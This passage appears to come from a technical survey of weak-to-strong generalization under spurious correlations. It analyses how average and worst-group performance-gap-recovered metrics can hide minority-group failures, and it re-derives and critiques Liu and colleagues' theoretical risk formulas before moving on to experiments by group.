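Random errors in labeling the cue usually raise measured worst-group accuracy, because they mix in examples from groups where the model does well. The effect can be large when the worst group is rare. If a test set had the same make-up as the Waterbirds training split and an annotator got 10% of the backgrounds wrong, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land would stay in their group, and about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would join them. Two-thirds of the images in that group would then be easy ones. Model A's measured accuracy on the group would be 83% instead of 60%, which would still be the lowest of the four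 groups. Even a 1% error rate would raise it to about 65%. The effect is much smaller in a balanced test set, where a 10% error rate would raise it only to about 63%.

Mistakes in the true label can have the opposite effect, because the label determines both the group and the correct answer. If 1% of the landbirds on land are mislabeled "waterbird", 35 of them enter the group of waterbirds on land. Model A correctly identifies nearly all of these as landbirds, but each of these answers counts as an error. Its measured accuracy on the group would be about 38%. Mistakes in the cue annotations can also lower the score if they are not random, for instance if an annotator tends to write "land" for the same murky images that the model gets wrong.

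If the mistakes are random and enough annotations have been checked to estimate how common they are, simple algebra can correct the measured accuracies. In the balanced example with 10% errors, Model A's measured accuracies for waterbirds on land and on water are 63.4% and 90.6%. Each is 90% of that group's true accuracy plus 10% of the other's, and solving the two equations gives true accuracies of 60% and 94%. For cases where the error pattern is unknown and the data has only a probability of group membership for each person, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) proposes a sensitivity analysis. The analyst recalculates the group's score under a range of assumptions about the errors and reports the lowest and highest results.

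Wrong annotations in the training data can produce a worse model, but they don't distort the measurement as long as the test annotations are right. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with group DRO to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the spurious cue is sex. They replaced the annotation for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the correct four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right annotation and 37.8% for ordinary training.

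## How a good average can hide a failing group

A student can do worse than its supervisor on a minority group and still have a fairly high overall PGR. In this invented example, the minority group makes up 5% of the test set, and a spurious cue points to the wrong label for that group's examples. Group PGR is the usual PGR formula applied to the accuracies within one group.

| | Share | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
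|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 0.875 |
| Minority | 5% | 40% | 30% | 80% | −0.25 |
| **Natural average** | | 87.5% | 93.65% | 97.1% | **0.64** |

In a test set of 10,000 examples, the ceiling gets 960 more right than the supervisor, 760 of them in the majority and 200 in the minority. The student gets 665 more right than the supervisor in the majority but 50 fewer in the minority. Because the majority gain is much larger than the minority loss, the student still has a net gain of 615, which is 0.64 of the ceiling's gain.

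With this supervisor and ceiling, an average PGR of 0.64 means only that the student's overall accuracy is 93.65%. Its minority accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if it scores 98.6% on the majority, to 100%, if it scores 93.3% on the majority.

The same cancellation occurs in research on benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) considers a correction that leaves scores too high on half of the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half. The average error is zero, but every score is still wrong. The paper recommends averaging the absolute errors instead. For a weak-to-strong student, reporting each group's gain or loss separately is simpler.

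### Average PGR as a weighted mean

Let $p_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$, and let $w_g$, $s_g$ and $c_g$ be the accuracies of the weak supervisor, student and ceiling on that group. Each model's overall accuracy is the sum of its group accuracies times the shares, so

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_g p_g (s_g - w_g)}{\sum_g p_g (c_g - w_g)}$$

Call $c_g - w_g$ the group's recoverable gap. (This is different from the group gap, which compares groups, not models.) The student's gain on a group, $s_g - w_g$, equals the group's PGR times its recoverable gap. Substituting this into the numerator gives

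$$\text{PGR}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g v_g \, \text{PGR}_g, \qquad v_g = \frac{p_g (c_g - w_g)}{\sum_h p_h (c_h - w_h)}$$

Average PGR is therefore a weighted mean of the group PGRs. A group's weight is its share times its recoverable gap, divided by the sum of these products over all groups. In the example, the products are 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 for the majority and 0.05 × 40 = 2 for the minority, so the weights are 79% and 21%.

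In average PGR, the 5% minority counts for about four times its share because the supervisor is so far below the ceiling on that group. This is likely to be common with spurious cues, since a supervisor that relies on the cue does badly on the minority, while a ceiling trained on correct labels may not. Weighting the group PGRs by share alone would give 0.82 instead of 0.64, which would hide more of the minority's failure.

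But the 21% is a weight on the minority's PGR, not on its accuracy. One percentage point of accuracy is an eighth of the majority's recoverable gap and a fortieth of the minority's. A one-point gain in the student's accuracy therefore adds about 0.1 to average PGR if it is on the majority and about 0.005 if it is on the minority. The exact ratio is 19 to 1, the same as the ratio of the groups' sizes, so a training method that gains one point on the majority can lose almost 19 on the minority and still raise average PGR.

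Suppose a second student scores 95% on the majority and 60% on the minority. Its group PGRs are 0.625 and 0.5, so it has recovered at least half of the gap in each group. Its average PGR is 0.60, slightly below the first student's 0.64. A researcher choosing by average PGR would pick the first student, which gets 70% of the minority wrong.

Comparing average PGR with the share-weighted mean of the group PGRs shows which groups recovered more. The difference between them is

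$$\text{PGR}_{\text{avg}} - \sum_g p_g \text{PGR}_g = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{recoverable gap}, \text{PGR})}{\text{mean recoverable gap}}$$

where the covariance and the mean both use the shares $p_g$. A negative difference, as in the example (0.64 minus 0.82), means that the groups with more to recover tended to recover a smaller fraction of it.

Physics teachers have used a version of this comparison for years. "Normalized gain" is a class's improvement between two tests divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score, which is PGR with the ceiling fixed at 100%. Teachers can calculate it from the class averages, or calculate it for each student and average the results. According to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), a higher figure from the first method than from the second indicates that students with low scores on the first test had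 the higher gains. This follows from the identity, because using the class averages weights each student by the marks he or she still had to gain.

Results on corrupted photographs show a difference of this kind in real data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used the image classifier AlexNet to supervise a stronger one, DINO ResNet50, on 19 types of corruption such as blur and noise. PGR ranged from 44% for altered colour saturation to −9% for glass blur. The plain mean of the 19 values is about 6.7%, but weighting each by its recoverable gap gives about 4.2%. The three highest PGRs came from corruptions with gaps of only 12 to 16 points, compared with an average of about 26. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student for each corruption, so the 19 values are not group PGRs of one model, but they are averaged in the same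 way.

### The same models on a different test set

The weights depend on each group's share of the test set, so changing the shares alone can change average PGR. On a balanced test set, the supervisor in the first example would score 65%, the student 63.5% and the ceiling 89%. PGR would be −1.5/24, or about −0.06, compared with nearly two-thirds on the original test set.

| Minority's share of the test set | Weight of the minority's PGR | Average PGR |
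|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 83% | −0.06 |

Average PGR reaches zero when the minority makes up about 41% of the test set. On a balanced test set, the minority's PGR gets five times the weight of the majority's because its recoverable gap is five times as large. Average PGR therefore differs from the plain mean of the two group PGRs, which is 0.31.

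The contrast between 5% and 50% is realistic, since the Waterbirds training split and the balanced test set of Liu and colleagues differ by that much. If one team tested a student on images with the training proportions and another used a balanced set, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same three models without either making a mistake. A reader can calculate PGR for any mix from all three models' group accuracies, but not from an average PGR alone.

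When every recoverable gap is positive, the weights are positive too, so average PGR lies between the lowest and highest group PGRs. The test mix can therefore change the sign of average PGR only if some group PGRs are positive and others negative. If the student's PGR is the same on every group, the mix makes no difference.

### When the ceiling is no better on a group

The weighted-mean formula fails if a group's recoverable gap is zero, but the formula with undivided gains still works as long as the overall gap isn't zero. If the ceiling in the first example scored only 40% on the minority, the same as the supervisor, the majority would have all the weight and a PGR of 0.875. But the average PGR would be 0.81, because the student's losses on the minority would still reduce the numerator.

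A negative recoverable gap is more misleading. Suppose that two groups are equally common:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Group B | 70% | 74% | 66% | −1 |
| **Average** | 75% | 79.5% | 78% | **1.5** |

The student beats its supervisor on both groups, yet its PGR on group B is −1. Group B's weight is also negative, at −67%, so the negative PGR raises the average above either group's own PGR. For a group with a negative weight, it is safer to report the gain in points. Physics teachers have a similar problem with students who get full marks on the first test. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) points out that if such a student does worse on the second test, the normalized gain is minus infinity. Any class average that includes that student is then minus infinity too.

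A strong model trained on correct labels can do worse than a weak one on a minority group, because the training sample may be skewed so that a spurious cue usually predicts the label. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making models larger improved their average error but increased their worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the lowest among models large enough to fit every training example was 42.4%. If the small model supervised the best of these large models, the ceiling (the large model trained on correct labels) would have a worst-group accuracy about 16 points below the supervisor's.

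*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion. In its experiments with ordinary training, increasing model size never lowered worst-group accuracy, and pretrained models improved with size. This result is arguably the better guide to weak-to-strong experiments, because those experiments normally use pretrained models.

Pretraining doesn't rule out negative gaps, though. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studied 194 models that process both images and text. In comparisons where only model size varied, larger models were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test of robustness to spurious cues, was 4.2% lower. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions. In 375 combinations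 of a question category and a pair of models, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Neither study was a weak-to-strong experiment, but their results suggest that the stronger model may not be more accurate on every group.

### Three versions of worst-group PGR

A natural response to all this is to report PGR for the worst group, but that phrase can refer to at least three quantities. They can differ widely even for two groups:

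| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Group PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 75% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Group B | 70% | 60% | 90% | −0.5 |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 40% | 60% | 90% | |

**PGR of the worst-group accuracies** is 0.4. It takes each model's lowest accuracy and puts the three numbers into the formula:

$$\frac{\min_g s_g - \min_g w_g}{\min_g c_g - \min_g w_g} = \frac{60 - 40}{90 - 40} = 0.4$$

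The PGR of 0.4 is the fraction of the improvement in guaranteed accuracy that the student recovered. But the supervisor's 40% is its accuracy on group A and the student's 60% is its accuracy on group B, so 0.4 is neither group's PGR nor an average of the two.

**PGR of the supervisor's worst group** is 0.7. It compares all three models on group A, where the supervisor is least accurate, so it measures how well the student corrected the supervisor's main weakness. It doesn't count losses on other groups, and this student lost 10 points on group B.

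**The lowest group PGR** is −0.5. It identifies the group on which the student recovered the least, whether or not any model's accuracy is low there. Only this version of the three shows the loss on group B.

The lowest group PGR is also the most sensitive to noise, because small gaps magnify sampling error and taking the minimum tends to select unlucky results. A very low result may therefore come from a group on which the supervisor was already almost as good as the ceiling.

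If all three models have the same worst group, the PGR of the worst-group accuracies equals the PGR of the supervisor's worst group. In the 95/5 example, the minority is the worst group for every model and also has the lowest PGR, so all three versions equal −0.25. The versions diverge when the worst group changes from one model to another, which can happen because the student does much better than the supervisor on the supervisor's worst group.

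If every recoverable gap is positive and the lowest group PGR is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, the other two versions are also at least $m$. The PGR of the supervisor's worst group is at least $m$ by definition. For the PGR of the worst-group accuracies, each student accuracy $s_g$ is at least $(1-m)w_g + m c_g$, so the student's worst-group accuracy is at least $(1-m)\min_g w_g + m \min_g c_g$, which makes this PGR at least $m$. A paper that reports a lowest group PGR of 0.5 has therefore shown that the other two versions are at least 0.5. If $m$ is negative, the guarantee no longer holds for the PGR of the worst-group accuracies.

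A paper may also mean the PGR of the pooled minority. Liu and colleagues' theory has only two groups, and they treat accuracy on an all-minority test set as the counterpart of worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds has two minority groups, and pooling them could hide a failure on one, as bias-conflicting accuracy can.

### The benefit ratio

Group PGR is older than weak-to-strong training. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, proposed the same formula for semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, usually by generating pseudolabels for the latter. For a group $P$, they defined the benefit ratio as

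$$\text{BR}(P) = \frac{a_{\text{semi}}(P) - a_{\text{baseline}}(P)}{a_{\text{ideal}}(P) - a_{\text{baseline}}(P)}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on the group. The baseline model learns only from the labelled examples, the ideal model learns from the whole data set with correct labels, and the semi-supervised model learns from correct labels where they exist and pseudolabels elsewhere. These models correspond to the supervisor, ceiling and student in the weak-to-strong setup. The main difference is that semi-supervised learning doesn't require the student to be more capable than the model that produced the pseudolabels.

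Zhu and colleagues call an algorithm fair if every group has the same benefit ratio. By the weighting identity, such an algorithm would have the same average PGR on every test mix. Its accuracy could still differ between groups. With the supervisor and ceiling of the 95/5 example, a student with a PGR of 0.5 on both groups would score 94% on the majority and 60% on the minority.

Their theory explains why the ratios tend to be unequal. It covers a simple procedure that is close to weak-to-strong training: train the baseline to convergence, use it to label the remaining data, then train once on everything. Let $N$ be the total number of training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final model's error rate is at most

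$$\eta + \nu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

The first term, $\eta$, is the fraction of wrong labels in the combined training set, which equals the baseline's error rate times the fraction of examples it labelled. The second, $\nu$, measures how ambiguous the pseudolabels are and is zero if each pseudolabel is a single definite answer. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the data set grows.

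The proof starts with the model's error rate against the pseudolabels, and a standard bound on that rate gives the last two terms. Measuring against the true labels instead can raise the error only on examples with wrong pseudolabels, so it adds at most $\eta$. More unlabelled data reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the wrong pseudolabels.

Zhu and colleagues then apply this bound within a group and compare it with similar bounds for the baseline and ideal models. If the true labels and pseudolabels are equally unambiguous, this gives an approximate benefit ratio:

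$$\widehat{\text{BR}}(P) = 1 - \frac{\eta_P}{\Delta_P}, \qquad \Delta_P = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N_{P,\text{labelled}}}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N_P}}$$

The numerator $\eta_P$ is the harm from wrong pseudolabels in the group, and $\Delta_P$ is the benefit from having more examples. For example, if two groups have 100 labelled examples each out of 10,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05, $\Delta_P$ is about 0.27. If 5% of one group's pseudolabels are wrong, its approximate benefit ratio is 0.81. If 28% of the other's are wrong, its ratio is −0.05, and the formula predicts that it will end up slightly worse than it started. Groups that start with worse pseudolabels gain less and can get worse, which is the pattern the paper's title describes.

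Rarity has two opposite effects in this formula. A group with few labelled examples will probably have worse pseudolabels, which raises $\eta_P$, but it also has more to gain from extra data, which raises $\Delta_P$. The numbers of examples are "effective" numbers, which can exceed the group's actual size if learning about one group helps with another. For instance, training on landbirds in forests may help a model classify landbirds on water.

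The approximation is better evidence for how groups compare than for whether a particular group will gain. It is a ratio of differences between upper bounds, so it does not bound the benefit ratio itself. If the baseline's error were as high as its bound allows, the approximate ratio would always be negative, however much unlabelled data there was. In the example, the group with 5% wrong labels gets a good result because its baseline's error is far below its bound of about 30%.

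The harm term also assumes that the student copies every wrong pseudolabel. Zhu and colleagues show that the term is nearly exact when the final model reproduces almost all of its pseudolabels, but a strong student may reject some of the wrong ones because of what it learned in pretraining, which the formula doesn't account for. On the other hand, a weak-to-strong student usually has no ground-truth labels mixed in with its pseudolabels, so the supervisor's whole error rate enters the bound.

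Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly follow the predicted pattern, but some groups with low baseline accuracy do benefit. The researchers suggest two reasons. Large networks and good algorithms can learn enough from the additional data that one group can improve without making another worse. Many semi-supervised methods also produce new pseudolabels throughout training, which gives the model repeated chances to correct early mistakes. Plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning doesn't provide these repeated chances because the supervisor labels the data only once.

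## What theory predicts for average and minority error

Zhu and colleagues' bound assumes that the student repeats every wrong pseudolabel. In Liu and colleagues' model, the student instead filters out part of the supervisor's error. Two theorems give the supervisor's and the student's risk on majority, minority and mixed test data. They help explain how a student can gain on one kind of test data and lose on another. However, the formula given for mixed data actually describes something else.

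### The model

The task is to predict a number whose true value is a fixed weighted sum of the input's $d_z$ core features, where $d_z$ is large. Each label is the true value plus random noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. Each input also has a group feature, a short list of numbers that doesn't affect the true value. Its mean is zero in the majority group and $\mu_\xi$ in the minority group, and its variance is $\sigma_\xi^2$ in every direction within each group. In the example of cows and camels, the core features describe the animal, and the group feature represents whether the background is typical for it.

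Both models have frozen features from pretraining, and fine-tuning fits only a linear output layer. The frozen features are the core features and the products of each core feature with a few components of the group feature. These products represent the background, because the animal and the typicality of its surroundings together determine what the surroundings are (a cow in typical surroundings is in a pasture). The correct output layer gives every product a weight of zero.

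For each core feature, the supervisor (the paper's "teacher") has $p_T$ weights to estimate, one for the feature itself and $p_T - 1$ for its products. The student has $p_S$, which is never more than $p_T$. Both models could represent the truth exactly, so the student is "strong" only in that it has fewer superfluous weights and needs less data to estimate its weights accurately.

The minority can have a different share in each of three data sets:

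- $\eta_\ell$ is its share of the $n$ labelled examples used to train the supervisor.
- $\eta_u$ is its share of the $N$ unlabelled examples that the supervisor labels for the student.
- $\eta_t$ is its share of the test data. A value of 0 means a majority-only test, 1 means a minority-only test, and ½ is what the paper calls the average.

The last factor is how similarly the two models represent the group feature. Let the columns of $T$ and $S$ be the directions of the group feature that the supervisor and student use, respectively. Their similarity matrix is $\Xi = T^\top S$, and the sum of its squared entries, $\|\Xi\|_F^2$, ranges from 0 (unrelated directions) to $p_S - 1$ (the supervisor has all of the student's directions). The vectors $\mu_T = T^\top\mu_\xi$ and $\mu_S = S^\top\mu_\xi$ are the parts of the group difference that the supervisor's and student's features capture.

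### The two theorems

The theorems describe a limit in which the numbers of core features and examples all grow together, with $d_z/n$ approaching $\gamma_z$ and $d_z/N$ approaching $\nu_z$. A small $\nu_z$ means plentiful pseudolabels. Theorem 1 gives the supervisor's expected excess risk (squared error against the true values):

$$\text{ER}_{\eta_t}(\text{supervisor}) \to \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left(p_T + (\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\frac{\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

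The factor in front is larger when the labels are noisier or scarcer. Inside the brackets, $p_T$ accounts for the error from estimating $p_T$ weights per core feature, and the second term accounts for the error from testing on a different mix than the labelled data has.

Theorem 2, written here with the remainder from its formal version, gives the student's:

$$\text{ER}_{\eta_t}(\text{student}) \to \sigma_y^2\gamma_z\left(p_{T\wedge S} + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} + E\right)$$

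$$E = \left(p_S+\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\,(\eta_u-\eta_t)^2\right)\left(p_T-p_{T\wedge S}\right)\nu_z$$

Here $p_{T\wedge S} = 1+\|\Xi\|_F^2$ counts the supervisor's noisy weights that the student can reproduce. It is at most $p_S$, so this part of the student's risk can't exceed the supervisor's. The middle term combines the mismatch between the student's pool and the supervisor's data with the mismatch between the test data and the pool. The remainder $E$ goes to zero as the number of pseudolabels grows.

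The reasoning behind $p_{T\wedge S}$ comes from the earlier model of Dong and colleagues, which has no groups and in which the student inherits only the errors on shared features. Their example is recognising a car's brand. The weak model relies on the car's design and the strong model on its logo, so the supervisor's errors are almost unrelated to the features the student uses.

The examples below give risks in units of $\sigma_y^2\gamma_z$ and assume plentiful pseudolabels. In these examples, $D = \|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$ is the squared distance between the groups in the supervisor's features, measured in standard deviations.

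### When the two training shares are equal

If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the mismatch between the pool and the supervisor's data disappears. The student's middle term is then $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\|\Xi\mu_S\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, compared with $(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$ for the supervisor. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student always outperforms the supervisor in this case, given enough pseudolabels, because it has less error from label noise and handles the shift in groups at least as well. The gain is larger when the two models are less alike.

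The second half of that argument requires $\|\Xi\mu_S\| \le \|\mu_T\|$. The inequality holds if the supervisor's features capture the whole difference between the groups, but the model's definitions don't guarantee it. Suppose the supervisor has one group direction, which doesn't respond to the group, so $\mu_T = 0$. The student also has one, halfway between the supervisor's direction and the direction in which the groups differ. The student approximates the supervisor's feature with its own, which does shift when the group changes, so $\|\Xi\mu_S\| > \|\mu_T\|$.

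When the minority makes up 5% of both training sets and the groups are $\sqrt{10}$ standard deviations apart, the supervisor's risk is 2 on any test set. The student's risk is 1.5 on test data with the same 5% share, but about 3.8 on the minority. Matching the two training shares therefore keeps the student from doing worse than the supervisor on data like its training data, but not necessarily on the minority.

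### When they differ

The effect of unequal shares is easiest to see when the models represent the group feature in unrelated ways, so $\Xi = 0$. The student's risk is then $1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2D$, which doesn't depend on the test share. The supervisor's error varies with the group feature, but the student has no matching feature, so it can't reproduce that variation. It learns the average of that error over the unlabelled pool and applies it everywhere. The supervisor is most reliable near the centre of its own labelled data, so this average is worse when the pool is centred elsewhere.

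Subtracting the student's risk from the supervisor's gives the gain:

$$p_T - 1 + \left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]D$$

For a given supervisor and test set, the gain falls as the squared difference between the minority shares in the two training sets grows. In the paper's example of failure, the minority makes up 40% of the labelled data and 10% of the pool. At $\eta_t = ½$ the bracket equals 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its supervisor once $D$ exceeds $12.5(p_T-1)$. With $p_T = 2$, this happens when the groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and adding pseudolabels doesn't help.

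The theory implies that balancing the unlabelled pool can reduce the gain. If the supervisor learned from data with a 5% minority, the best pool for an unrelated student also has a 5% minority. The best share changes when the student's features respond to the group and overlap with the supervisor's. In one set of calculations, Liu and colleagues kept the labelled data at 10% minority and the similarity low while increasing $\|\mu_S\|^2$ from 0.1 to 10. The best minority share for the pool rose from 10% to 34%. Simulations with 2,048 core features closely matched the formulas.

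### A gap of zero

Liu and colleagues also derive a formula for the group gap in the student's expected excess risk:

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\gamma_z}{\sigma_\xi^2}\left|2(\eta_\ell-\eta_u)\mu_T^\top\Xi\mu_S - (1-2\eta_u)\left(\|\Xi\mu_S\|^2+\nu_z(p_T-p_{T\wedge S})\|\mu_S\|^2\right)\right|$$

When $\Xi = 0$, every term with the supervisor's training share is zero. The student's gap is then zero if the pool is balanced, because $1-2\eta_u = 0$, or if the supply of pseudolabels is unlimited, whatever the pool's balance. When the models are highly similar, the student's gap depends on how skewed the supervisor's data were.

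The formula for the gap leaves out any error that both groups share, so a zero gap can't count as weak-to-strong success by itself. For example, according to the theorems, when $p_T = 2$ and $D = 10$, a supervisor trained with a 5% minority has a risk of about 2.0 on the majority and 11.0 on the minority, while an unrelated student trained on a balanced pool has a risk of about 3.0 on both. The gap falls from 9 to zero, and the student does much better than its supervisor on the minority, but its risk on the majority is about 50% higher.

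### Checking the formula on a mixture

A fixed model's risk on a mixture of two groups must be the weighted mean of its risks on each group, as with accuracy. The theorems don't satisfy this because their terms are quadratic in $\eta_t$, while a weighted mean is linear in it.

The discrepancy is clearest for a supervisor trained on balanced data. Theorem 1 gives it a risk of $p_T + D/4$ on both the majority and the minority, but only $p_T$ on an equal mix of the two. The risk on a mixture should be the weighted mean of the group risks, which here is also $p_T + D/4$. In general, the formula for the supervisor is below that mean by $\eta_t(1-\eta_t)D$, which is zero for a single group and largest at $\eta_t = ½$.

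The paper's example of failure has the same problem. With $p_T = 2$ and $D = 20$, the supervisor's risk is 5.2 on the majority, 9.2 on the minority and 2.2 on the supposed mix. The student's risk is 2.8 on all three. By these figures, the student beats its supervisor on each group but loses on the two combined, which is impossible.

The problem comes from the proofs. Liu and colleagues define the data as a mixture of two groups, one centred at zero and the other at $\mu_\xi$. The group feature's second-moment matrix, which contains the average products of its components, is then $\sigma_\xi^2 I + \eta\,\mu_\xi\mu_\xi^\top$. The proofs have $\eta^2$ in place of $\eta$, which gives the second moments of a single Gaussian centred at $\eta\mu_\xi$, between the two group centres.

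This changes what the three test cases describe. At $\eta_t = 0$ and $\eta_t = 1$ the cloud sits on a real group, so the "majority" and "minority" test sets match their names. At $\eta_t = 1/2$ it sits midway between the groups. For the photographs, the "average" case is then a set in which nearly every background is about half typical, rather than an even mix of typical and atypical backgrounds. In the training data, a 5% minority likewise becomes a slight shift of all the examples, with no separate cluster of rare ones. Even the minority risk is therefore that of a supervisor that had no true minority examples to learn from.

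The close match with simulations doesn't settle the matter, because simulations that drew the group feature from a single cloud would match too.

### The same model with two real groups

Replacing $\eta^2$ with $\eta$ and repeating the calculation shows which conclusions survive. The results below assume far more labelled examples than features, as well as plentiful pseudolabels. On group $g$ (0 for the majority, 1 for the minority), the supervisor's risk becomes

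$$p_T - 1 + \frac{1+(g-\eta_\ell)^2D}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)D}$$

and an unrelated student whose features don't respond to the group has a risk of

$$1+\frac{(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2D}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)D}$$

on both groups. The new denominator reflects the real minority examples in the labelled data. They help the supervisor learn that the products deserve no weight, and they help more when the groups are further apart.

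The student's risk still rises with the squared difference between the training shares. But the failure at 40% and 10% disappears:

| Test data | Supervisor, single cloud | Student, single cloud | Supervisor, two groups | Student, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.72 | 1.31 |
| Half and half | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.07 | 1.31 |
| Minority only | 9.2 | 2.8 | 2.41 | 1.31 |

This student gains over its supervisor on a half-and-half test for every pair of training shares up to ½. The supervisor's numerator on that test is $1 + [(½-\eta_\ell)^2 + ¼]D$, and the student's is $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2D$, which is at most $D/4$.

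The warning about zero gaps still holds. The next table again uses the supervisor with a 5% minority and the balanced pool, with $p_T = 2$ and $D = 10$. It adds a second student that also has $\Xi = 0$ but has a single group direction, which responds to the group as strongly as the supervisor's does.

| | Majority | Minority | Natural average (5% minority) | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
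| Supervisor | 1.69 | 7.80 | 2.00 | 4.75 |
| Student that doesn't register the group | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Student that does | 1.40 | 5.76 | 1.62 | 3.58 |

The student whose features don't respond to the group has no gap, but it is worse than its supervisor on the majority and on the natural average. The other student improves on both groups but still has a gap of more than 4. The gap formula therefore doesn't fully apply here, since it predicts a zero gap for any unrelated student with a balanced pool. When the data contain two real groups, any two features that respond to the group are correlated, even if they measure different things. So the student can partly infer which group an input belongs to and copy the supervisor's error for that group.

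PGR is easy to compute here because a ceiling trained on plentiful correct labels has an excess risk close to zero. The student with no gap has a PGR of −0.19 on the natural average and 0.50 on the balanced one. The other student, which registers the group, has a PGR of 0.19 and 0.24. The student that registers the group therefore does better on the natural average, while the student with no gap does better on the balanced average and on worst-group risk. The natural average is arguably the right guide if 95% of future inputs will come from the majority, but it is the wrong one for a user who needs a guarantee for every group.

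The counterexample with equal shares also holds. In it, the supervisor's risk is 2.00 on both groups, while the student's is 1.40 on the natural average and 2.80 on the minority. The student's PGR is therefore 0.30 on average and −0.40 on the minority, so even in this simple model a student can do better than its supervisor on average but worse on the minority.

### What the model leaves out

All the risks above are proportional to $\sigma_y^2$, so they would be zero with noiseless labels, however skewed the training data. This seriously limits the theory, because the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds failed on the rare groups even though nearly all their training labels were right. In the model, the supervisor relies on the background only because it has too few noisy examples to learn not to, and its pseudolabels for every input are correct on average over repeated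 draws of the noise. The theory doesn't cover a supervisor that can't recognise the bird and would rely on the background however much data it had.

Lei's *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes two explanations for a student's success. The student may have knowledge that its supervisor lacks, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently during fine-tuning. The paper's theorems cover only the second explanation, though the first may matter more for the original purpose of weak-to-strong research, because the strong model is supposed to have abilities beyond its supervisor's.

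The exact risks in Liu and colleagues' theorem are also accurate only when there are many labels. For Gaussian features and no groups, Dong and colleagues' formula for the supervisor's error from label noise divides by $n - d - 1$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples and $d$ is the supervisor's number of relevant features. The corresponding limit in the theorem in effect divides by $n$. With twice as many labelled examples as features, the true error from label noise is about double what the theorem gives. The student's error from label noise has the same divisor, so the correction changes the size of the gain but not its sign.

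The theory differs from most experiments in two further ways. First, it predicts squared error rather than accuracy. Squared error can rise without accuracy falling, because a prediction can move further from the true value and still fall on the right side of the cut-off between two classes. Liu and colleagues rely on image experiments, not a proof, to extend their conclusions to classification. Second, the theory models fine-tuning as training a linear layer on frozen features, which is a good description only while the network's internal features hardly change.

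Some theory lets the student's features change during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer nonlinear convolutional network trained by gradient descent under the supervision of a linear one. The data contain label-dependent signals of varying difficulty and label-independent noise, but no cue that points to the wrong label in a minority group.

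## Experiments that report results by group

A student can gain accuracy on average and still lose it on a minority group, but we can't learn from the theory how often this happens with real networks. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four image data sets. They reported average accuracy on all four and worst-group accuracy on the three that have defined groups.

### Data sets and models

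| Data set | Task | Spurious cue | Minority share of original training data | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% | 1,804 |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% | 792 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 810 |

In BFFHQ, the minority groups are young men and old women, who appear in 96 of the 19,200 original training images. Liu and colleagues made BG-COCO by combining cats and dogs from one photo collection with living rooms, dining rooms and parks from another.

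ImageNet-9 has no defined groups. In its original training images, each object has a background from another image of the same class, so the background always matches the object's class. The test images have random backgrounds. Liu and colleagues treat random backgrounds as a 50% minority. This is only a rough approximation, because with nine classes a random background would match the wrong class about eight times in nine.

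The experiments used five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-L, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The researchers froze each network and trained only a final classification layer, as in their theory. In each of the ten possible pairs, the network that was less accurate on a given data set was the supervisor, so the roles could switch between data sets.

### Changing the mix of the unlabelled pool

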